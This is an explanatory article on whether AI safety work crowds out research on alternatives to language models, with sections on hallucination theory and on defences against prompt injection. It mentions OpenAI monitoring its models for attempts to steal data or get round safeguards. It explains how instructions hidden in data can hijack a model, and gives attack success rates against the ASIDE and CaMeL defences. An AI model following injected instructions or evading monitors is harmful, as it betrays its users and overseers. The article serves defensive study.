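Anthropic said in an August post that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, close to 3% of the headcount it reported for the end of September. It also paused some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

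Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training. The Russian magazine Профиль reported in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing to check how its models behaved and whether its new safeguards worked.

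The engineers Anthropic moved had been building products, and both companies held back training of their own advanced models. Neither company is known to have moved anyone off research on new architectures or cancelled an experiment in it. This is limited evidence against the idea that mitigation takes resources from fundamental research first, because companies rarely announce the end of a small research project, and the 150 engineers' former teams might have replaced them with people from elsewhere.

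A pause in training could even help exploratory research for a while. Around 80% of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power either cannot be cancelled or require payment whether or not the company uses the capacity. A company with such commitments will want to use the chips that a delayed training run leaves free, and could give them to customers, safety tests or researchers with small experiments waiting. Neither company has published what happened to the freed capacity.

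Monitoring is likely to have a more lasting effect, because it uses computing power for as long as the models run. OpenAI's new system monitors its most capable models for attempts to steal data, enter other systems without permission or get round safeguards. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A team with a fixed allocation of 1,000 chips would therefore have about 833 left to run models, a sixth fewer, even if every researcher stayed in the same job.

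Monitoring adds to the resources needed for work on the most capable models, which are mostly conventional LLMs. Someone testing a new memory design on a small model might not need monitoring at all, so such experiments could take fewer resources relative to work on the largest LLMs. That advantage would disappear once the design worked well enough to need a test at full scale.

AI agents may also be reducing what a team loses when an engineer transfers out, if they can take over some of the engineer's work. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and contributed to more than 90% of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments with the help of agents. But more experiments need more chips, so research teams could compete less for people and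 more for computing power. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and agents won't make up for any neglect of fundamental questions unless someone assigns them to work on those questions.

Work on existing kinds of model doesn't appear to have slowed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers many months before the August transfers, so it can't isolate their effect. Faster progress in LLMs also need not involve any work on their limits. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have shown whether a shortage of staff or chips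 was limiting research.

### Did exploratory teams shrink?

No public evidence has emerged that exploratory research teams at OpenAI or Anthropic shrank after the incidents, or that either company gave safety as a reason for cutting one. Before the incidents, in October 2025, Meta eliminated about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory. Meta said it made the cuts because smaller teams would make decisions faster.

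Job advertisements could provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of openings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers could sort them into safety, products, improvements to existing models and research on new designs, and compare the months before and after August 2026. It would support the claim if openings for research on new designs fell while safety openings rose, especially if total hiring stayed the same. But companies don't advertise internal transfers, so this method would have missed Anthropic's 150 engineers. Many advertisements are also too vague to show whether a researcher would work on a new architecture or on the next version of an existing one.

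Anthropic could provide a more direct test by repeating the measurement it took in July, before it announced the transfers. It plans to have outside evaluators work at the company with access to internal data and monitor the figures it has begun to publish. The evaluators would need to add a category for research on fundamental limits and record refused requests for chips.

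## What else could be squeezing research on alternatives to language models?

The commercial success of LLMs could keep research on other designs small even if nobody worked on safety. Customers pay for LLMs, so companies use their chips to improve LLMs, investors back start-ups that build on them, and students learn the skills those employers want. If this is the main cause, cutting safety research would do little for other designs, because most of the freed money and chips would go toward improving LLMs.

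### Whom the critics blame

François Chollet blames OpenAI for both secrecy and hype. In a podcast interview quoted in the blog post *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024), he complained that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their most advanced research. He also said that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He estimated that secrecy and hype had together delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and apply its knowledge as broadly as people do, by 5 to 10 years.

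Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that venture capitalists wanted to invest only in LLMs, so there was "no oxygen left for anything else". He attributed much of this to crowd psychology and expected it to change once enough people saw that hallucinations limit what LLMs can earn. Marcus wants researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach that reasons with explicit rules.

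Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, blames the direction technology companies have chosen. According to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), he warned in January 2026 that they were heading for a "dead end" and urged a shift towards systems that better understand the physical world. His earlier advice on running a laboratory suggests how a company might go wrong. He told managers not to judge researchers mainly on short-term results, and to shield promising but unorthodox projects from senior executives.

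Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason some alternatives might deserve fewer resources. In his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", he argued that methods using large amounts of data and computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Adding a symbolic element to today's AI "is probably a mistake", he said in an article that Scientific American reprinted in November 2025 as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* If he is right, symbolic research shrank because it worked less well. But his argument doesn't favour LLMs in particular, since other designs might also make good use of more computing power.

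The critics disagree about what should come after LLMs. LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods, which Marcus wants, "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Money taken from LLMs might therefore not go to the alternative either of them prefers. None of the four blames safety work in these remarks.

### Did AI research narrow?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, published before ChatGPT existed, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured how varied the subjects of AI papers on arXiv were. They used a topic model, a program that infers a paper's subjects from its words, and found that variety had stagnated in the years before the study. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research, and more influential. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) that needed a lot of data and computing power. They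 did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses in fields such as health.

The timing is evidence against safety research as the cause of the stagnation. Klinger and colleagues revised their paper in January 2022, before the rapid growth in safety papers that Silva recorded. Companies were also neglecting AI ethics along with alternative methods, so studying AI's harms does not seem to have drawn them away from those alternatives. However, we can't tell from the study whether companies caused the stagnation or joined a field that was already losing variety.

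Klinger and colleagues explain how a field can settle on one design partly by luck. Many of deep learning's main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, helped by chips developed for video games. Success then attracted money, which paid for more data and computing power and made deep learning even more attractive.

Individual researchers also have little reason to preserve a variety of approaches, because the few who work on alternatives give something up for a benefit that everyone shares. If an unfashionable design had a 5% chance of replacing the transformer in twenty years, the field might benefit from having ten people work on it, but each of them would probably publish and earn more by improving LLMs.

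*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracks the rapid spread of LLMs across 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. At ACL, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, although the conference nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. Some translation research may now use LLMs and appear under different keywords.

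These figures also cast doubt on one of Chollet's comparisons. He said AI had advanced faster in 2015 or 2016, with about a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions. The five conferences accepted only about six times as many papers in 2024 as in 2017. Paper counts leave out some people who build products, but the number of people doing publishable research probably grew far less than a thousandfold.

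*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the wording of scientific papers from before and after LLMs became available. The variety of topics barely changed in physics and mathematics, but the paper describes computer science as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Such measurements can mislead. Health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, but this was partly because the papers' format had become more alike, and much of the change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

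### Computing power and academic jobs

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By 2021, companies' image classification models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out".

Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and Epoch AI identified none from universities. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in two and a half years, so a university that kept the same computers would fall much further behind. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme for shared American computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half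 years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent version.

The closest thing to direct evidence of displacement comes from interviews by Ahmed and his colleagues, in which many researchers said they had abandoned certain lines of research because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with companies. Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution* quotes Ahmed's account from a *Financial Times* article. The researchers knew what they had given up and why, which a count of papers cannot show. But Ahmed gave no numbers, and he specifically said that academics could not build models like GPT-4, so some of the abandoned projects may have been attempts to build LLMs rather than alternatives to them.

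A shortage of chips could even push academics towards alternatives that need fewer resources. Jiayuan Mao, according to Scientific American, combined a neural network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that reasons about where they are. She says a neural network alone would have needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needed 70,000 and still reached 92% with 7,000. Her result applies to a narrow visual task, and nobody knows whether a system as general as an LLM could make do with similarly few examples.

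Companies have also drawn people away from universities. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review, gives the same figure for PhDs and links this brain drain to companies' over-representation at major conferences. If Olson's estimate of safety staff is roughly right, safety teams can have hired only a small share of the people universities lost.

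Researchers who join a company can still work on new designs. Google researchers, for example, invented the transformer in 2017. But if company research is usually less varied, as Klinger and colleagues found, someone with an unusual subject is less likely to keep it after moving. Companies may also prefer to hire people who already work on deep learning. If so, the move changes what researchers study less than the comparison suggests.

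### Secrecy, investors and benchmarks

Secrecy could harm research on both the limits of LLMs and alternatives to them. Chollet said large laboratories had tried his ARC puzzles, got bad results and published nothing. When such results go unpublished, outsiders have less evidence of where the most powerful models fail, and may repeat experiments that a company has already found useless.

There are some signs that companies are publishing less research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020. This fits Chollet's complaint, but it could also mean that other research grew faster. The wider AI community has engaged more with industry-funded papers, which cite recent work more often and older work less than papers without such funding. That could put older approaches at a disadvantage,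 including any that would work well with better computers, as deep learning did.

Marcus's claim about investors is too strong if taken literally. Safe Superintelligence and LeCun's start-up may be counterexamples. IBM backs neurosymbolic AI. Marcus named Google DeepMind as an exception because its protein-structure program AlphaFold, which he regards as neurosymbolic, had just won a Nobel Prize. Investors may still strongly prefer LLMs, but they have funded some alternatives.

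One reason for the preference is that the results of making LLMs larger are fairly predictable. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, quote OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In symbols,

intelligence ≈ a × log₁₀(resources) + b,

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount, a. Going from $10 million to $100 million brings the same improvement as going from $100 million to $1 billion. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, but an investor who believes the formula knows roughly what the next step will bring. Nobody can offer a similar forecast for an untested architecture.

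Benchmarks can add to this advantage. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked at 20 benchmarks for tasks such as translation and image recognition. Companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. A new design tested only on a small model will usually score below the leading models, even if it would improve faster with size.

Some alternatives face obstacles that would remain even if investors lost interest in LLMs. Jensen and colleagues propose six directions for AI, including neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware that imitates nerve cells. Its results can vary from one machine to another, it has few standard benchmarks, and it draws on so many sciences that young researchers may avoid it. Embodied AI, which learns through a robot's contact with the world, needs hardware that can survive that contact.

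A field can also neglect alternatives when money isn't short. Jensen and colleagues argue that early supporters of a successful approach naturally focus on what it can do, and that its limits become visible only later, when other researchers are busy using it. Its successor may be obvious only in retrospect, so even a funder who wants to support alternatives will have trouble choosing one. Jensen and colleagues argue for broad research programmes and credit American federal funding with supporting earlier alternatives long before anyone knew which would succeed.

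### What AI researchers think

Many researchers doubt that larger versions of current systems will be enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a study of the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level.

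Yet AAAI describes formal reasoning with guarantees of correctness as much less fashionable than generative AI. The contrast suggests that researchers don't choose their subjects solely by which approach they expect to reach AGI. Jobs, grants and available computers could explain the difference. So could scientific interest, because someone may think LLMs will never reach AGI and still find them the most useful or puzzling systems to study.

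The survey's sample is a poor guide to the whole field. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and only 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% came from North America. Academics who can't train the largest models may be more likely to doubt that size is enough, or may have stayed in universities because they already doubted it. The survey was also done before March 2025, and some respondents may have changed their minds as models improved.

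Respondents also chose which subjects to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. If 31% answered the question on scaling, the result rests on about 147 people. The usual margin of error would then be

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 147) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points. That would still leave a clear majority, but the formula assumes a random sample. People with strong doubts about scaling may have been keener to answer.

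In the AAAI study's questions on ethics and safety, 57.86% of respondents named a lack of resources for AI ethics research as a concern. Researchers who study harms and those who study alternatives may both be losing resources to commercial LLM research.

However, the panel calls improving the factual accuracy of LLMs "arguably the biggest area of AI research today". Most of the methods it lists, such as further training or looking up documents before answering, keep the model's basic design. That work counts as mitigation under the definition used here, although it falls outside Silva's narrow count of safety. If the panel is right, mitigation takes up far more effort than safety papers alone suggest. But companies would want more accurate chatbots even if they cared only about sales, so this effort is also part of the commercial boom.

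Commercial pressure may also affect which safety problems researchers study. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that industry's dominance has already shifted the focus of safety research. A safety project that helps a company sell its current model has an advantage over one that questions the model's design. Some of the apparent competition between safety and fundamental research could therefore come from companies favouring short-term work in both.

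### Comparing the size of the two pressures

LLM research has grown much more than safety research, so it could have displaced more work on other subjects. The table is based on the same pessimistic assumption as before, that each added paper displaced one on another subject. The last column shows the largest possible loss as a share of the papers that other subjects would otherwise have had in 2025.

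| Growing subject | Count | Papers a year | Greatest possible loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrowly defined | Silva | 34 (2020) to 1,282 (2025) | 6% |
| Safety, broadly defined | Chalkidis and Søgaard | About 600 (2022) to over 2,000 (2025) | 8–9% |
| Language models, by keyword | Khanbayov and Kurban | Under 340 (2022) to 3,720 (2025) | 17% |
| Generative AI | Chalkidis and Søgaard | About 900 (2022) to 9,000 (2025) | 47% |

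The two counts by Chalkidis and Søgaard give the fairest comparison, because they cover the same conferences and years. Generative AI could have displaced more than five times as much other research as safety could. The keyword count is lower for LLMs, probably because many papers use an LLM without listing "language model" as a keyword.

The rows overlap, since a paper on attacking a chatbot can count as both safety and generative AI. Generative AI also includes work on image generators and some of the research on what LLMs can't do. The 47% is therefore the most that subjects outside generative AI could have lost, and doesn't measure how much research on LLM limits the boom prevented. The boom may well have increased that research, since the number of papers on LLM limitations multiplied over the same years.

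### Did the boom also help other research?

The money and interest that LLMs attracted may have enlarged the whole field. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,080 in 2025. Even on the broader count by Chalkidis and Søgaard, papers outside generative AI grew from roughly 5,800 to 9,000. We can't tell from these totals whether LLMs caused the growth, and Khanbayov and Kurban make no claim about causes.

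Research on some other approaches grew very quickly. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Interest in neurosymbolic AI began to climb around 2021 and showed no sign of slowing by late 2025, according to research by Brandon Colelough described in Scientific American. That finding counts against the claim that LLMs leave no room for other approaches. But many neurosymbolic projects add a symbolic tool to an existing LLM, so the trend doesn't show that researchers are replacing LLMs.

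Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which subjects would surge from 2026 to 2028. Their list includes world models, which learn how an environment changes and are close to what LeCun wants. When they tested the method on past data, 27% of the subjects it picked later surged, compared with 13.5% of all subjects. World models therefore have a better chance than most subjects, though most of the method's earlier picks did not surge.

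The growth of LLMs makes it hard to isolate any effect of safety research on alternatives. As more people use LLMs, there are more harms to reduce, so this growth increases safety research while also drawing researchers away from other designs. Safety research could therefore grow as the share of research on alternatives shrank, even if safety research had no effect on alternatives.

Comparing countries could help separate the two causes. In the Georgetown data, safety's share of AI papers was higher in the United States than in China, and both countries later built large LLM industries. If safety were the main cause of the shortage, research on new architectures should have declined more in the United States. A similar decline in both countries would point to the commercial boom. The comparison would need recent figures on safety research in each country and have to allow for other differences,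 such as China's more limited access to advanced chips.

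## Can a harm be fixed while its architectural cause remains?

Critics often say that mitigation treats symptoms. OpenAI, for example, altered DALL-E 2's prompts instead of the model. If a failure comes from the way LLMs are built, each patch may last only until someone finds a case it doesn't cover. A shortage of research on limits would then be serious, because only that research could end the failure. The shortage matters less if patches can remove a harm for good.

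The answer is different for hallucination, prompt injection and mistakes in multi-step reasoning, three failures whose causes researchers understand fairly well.

### Why a model trained only on truths can still state falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that some models would state falsehoods even if their training data contained none. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. A model can learn from examples to tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523, but examples won't help it work out what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

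The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample leaves out. Suppose a training set contains 100 statements about birthdays, and 20 of them are about people who appear nowhere else in the set. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't mention the person it was about. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the training set.

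The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things really occur. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Similarly, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as it appears in real text. Since about 20% of real statements about birthdays concern people missing from the training set, about 20% of the model's statements must also go beyond what it has seen. The model has no information about these birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In general,

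hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections are small when the training set is large and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that in one version of the bound, a correction grows with the training set until the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with an extra assumption about the probabilities of different facts.

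The proof doesn't depend on the transformer, so a different architecture would not remove this source of error. The proof also leaves many hallucinations unexplained. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of articles, because most real titles appear many times in the training data. The same is probably true of court cases. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases. Better training or a different architecture might prevent a model from inventing them.

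### A worked example with 20% of facts seen once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose a model learns from 100 million examples about birthdays, of which 20 million concern people mentioned only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is at least

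0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18.

Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. In this case, their proof shows that some training method would produce one with an error rate of at most about 20.1%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 8%, because the third term would be much larger.

The number of people mentioned once indicates how often users will ask about people who are missing from the data altogether. The model may not get the people mentioned once wrong, and it might remember all 20 million of their birthdays.

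The paper also explains errors more generally by showing that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The language model judges them by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They proved that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, minus small corrections. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements will therefore write falsehoods about 20% of the time or more. This applies to errors with any cause, including a model design that can't represent the task well.

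### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Despite these proofs, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that every language model must hallucinate. They describe a simple program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never produces a false statement, but it isn't calibrated, because its mix of statements doesn't match that of real text. The theorem shows that a model can't both imitate text faithfully and avoid these errors. The halting-problem proof that LLMs must sometimes go wrong has a similar gap, since a model that declines a question hasn't given a wrong answer.

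Pre-training tends to make a model calibrated. If a model would predict better by giving slightly more probability to all the statements it rates as more likely, training will tend to make that change. Later training can reduce calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, because training that reduces hallucination should also reduce calibration.

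A patch can therefore work by removing one of the theorem's assumptions, without any change to the architecture, but the model then answers fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues cite related proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

### Why models guess instead of declining

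Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer.

This changes if wrong answers cost points. With a penalty of 3, the same guess earns on average

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6,

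so the model should decline. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). Guessing then pays only when the chance of being right is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used above, although the paper misprints it as 2.

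Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that adding a separate test for hallucination would do little good, because developers would still compete for high scores on tests that reward guessing. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead. Human feedback can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

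At least one widely used benchmark already penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score. The published figures are enough to estimate how often each model was wrong and how it would score under other rules.

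| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 10% | about 36% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | about 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. It would therefore rank higher on a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers and lower on one with a penalty of 1 for each.

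Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. The lowest rate in October was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, while the table implies about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

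These results show that developers can greatly reduce confident errors about isolated facts while keeping the usual architecture. Teaching a model to decline to answer doesn't supply the missing knowledge, but giving it access to a search engine or database often does. Kalai and colleagues warn that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the results aren't useful. Declining is also harder in longer texts. A biography may contain fifty claims, and a useful model would have to leave out the few it is unsure of and still write the rest.

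The new architectures that Britain's SOFAIR laboratory will look for are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent hallucinations about arbitrary facts. Existing models can avoid many of these errors by declining to answer, and a new architecture would still make them if it were trained to be calibrated.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is more closely tied to how LLMs process text. An LLM receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a recruiter asks an LLM to assess a job application, the request is an instruction and the application is data. The model processes both the same way, so it may follow an instruction in the application as if the recruiter had written it.

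David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness in websites. In SQL injection, a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent boundary between commands and other text, and that it may therefore never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

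Most defences try to teach an LLM to respect a boundary that its design doesn't enforce. Developers can train it to prioritise the user's instructions, mark text from outside sources, or repeat the user's request after that text. They can also use another model to remove suspicious passages before the LLM reads them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can often add these defences to existing systems, but that they generally rely on learned behaviour and offer no firm guarantee. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak because people can word the same instruction in many ways.

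David C recommends limiting the damage an attack can do, as well as its likelihood. For example, an LLM that reads emails from strangers should not have access to any tool that would be unsafe to give those strangers. Developers should also log what the system does and investigate failed attempts to use its tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may have to do without an LLM for that task.

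### Separating them inside the model

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. An LLM first converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A word normally gets the same embedding whether it appears in the user's request or in a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and changing each pair (a, b) to (−b, a). Even the first layer can then distinguish instructions from data.

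The rotation adds no parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers can apply it to an existing model without repeating pre-training, but they must fine-tune the model to use the distinction. The surrounding software must also identify which text is data. This is simple in an email program, where every incoming message is data, but harder in a general chatbot, where users paste documents into their requests.

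Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary versions of the same models, which had markers around the data and a prompt explaining which parts were instructions. Both versions received the same fine-tuning, which included no examples of attacks. The table shows how often attacks hidden in data succeeded, averaged across the six models.

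| Test | Ordinary model | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The models remained about as useful as before, with one exception on one measure. But the security results varied widely between models. On the in-distribution StruQ test, the attack success rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 47% to 8%, though the ordinary version's results differed greatly between training runs. For Llama 2 7B, the rate fell by less than one percentage point on that test and rose from 45% to 50% on the out-of-distribution test.

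In another experiment, the researchers left the injected text unchanged but gave it the embeddings normally used for instructions. The model then followed it almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself provides some of the protection.

However, the rotation only labels the data. Later layers still process data and instructions together, and nothing in the design stops data from affecting what the model does. ASIDE therefore only lowers the success rate of prompt injection attacks, even though it changes the architecture to address their cause. The tests covered only single exchanges with fairly small models, so we don't know how well ASIDE would protect a large model during a long task.

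Even a low success rate can be a serious problem for security. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 4.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92%. At 14.7%, it takes only 16 attempts to reach the same chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why reducing the success rate by two-thirds may slow an attacker down without providing lasting protection.

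### Separating them around the model

CaMeL, a system developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two LLMs without changing the models themselves. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads text from outside but can't use any important tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check every action against a set of rules.

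For example, a user might ask the system to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The planning LLM writes a program that fetches the notes, has the other LLM summarise them, and sends the summary to that colleague. Instructions in the notes can't add another recipient, because the planning LLM never reads the notes, but they could still distort the summary. CaMeL can also apply rules about data, such as one that prevents information from a private file from going to anyone without permission to read it.

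CaMeL resembles the solution to SQL injection more closely than training or filtering does, because its protection against new actions doesn't depend on an LLM recognising an attack. CaMeL can also check where the contents of an email came from. A sandbox, which limits the resources a program can reach, can't necessarily distinguish a proper message from a leak if it permits email.

The separation makes some tasks harder. The planning LLM can plan different actions for foreseeable situations, but it can't read a document and make a new plan. That is a problem if a user wants an assistant to do whatever a client's email requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises CaMeL's restricted form of Python. Some features of Python make it difficult to analyse a program before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will go. The paper recommends a simpler language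 designed for security.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness that appears when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent may include outside data in a request to another, which then treats the whole request as trusted. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning LLM gets only the instructions. On a multi-agent benchmark they built, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

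Even the small difference between 0.2% and 0.0% matters, because attackers can concentrate on a known gap. Multi-CaMeL's design also gives a reason to expect this kind of attack to fail, which is important because a benchmark score of zero doesn't normally prove that a system is secure. Multi-CaMeL made agents less successful at their tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five LLMs in the study and tended to be smaller for more capable models.

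ASIDE is closer to fundamental research because it changes the model's computation, while CaMeL is mitigation because it leaves the LLM unchanged. CaMeL still provides stronger protection because it can rule out certain actions altogether. We can't tell how much stronger from the published success rates, because they come from different tests. Zverev and colleagues suggest using both, which would make the LLM less likely to follow injected text and limit the consequences if it did.

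### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

The transformer's difficulty with state tracking is one case of a wider limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof translates the transformer into a circuit made of threshold gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a fixed number. For example, a gate that checks whether at most three inputs are 1 outputs 0 for 110011, which contains four 1s. They assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million tokens, each number would have some fixed multiple of 20 bits.

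With numbers of that size, threshold gates can do all of a transformer layer's arithmetic in a fixed number of stages. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit also has a fixed number of stages. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so the model can do more calculations at once but not a longer series in which each depends on the last.

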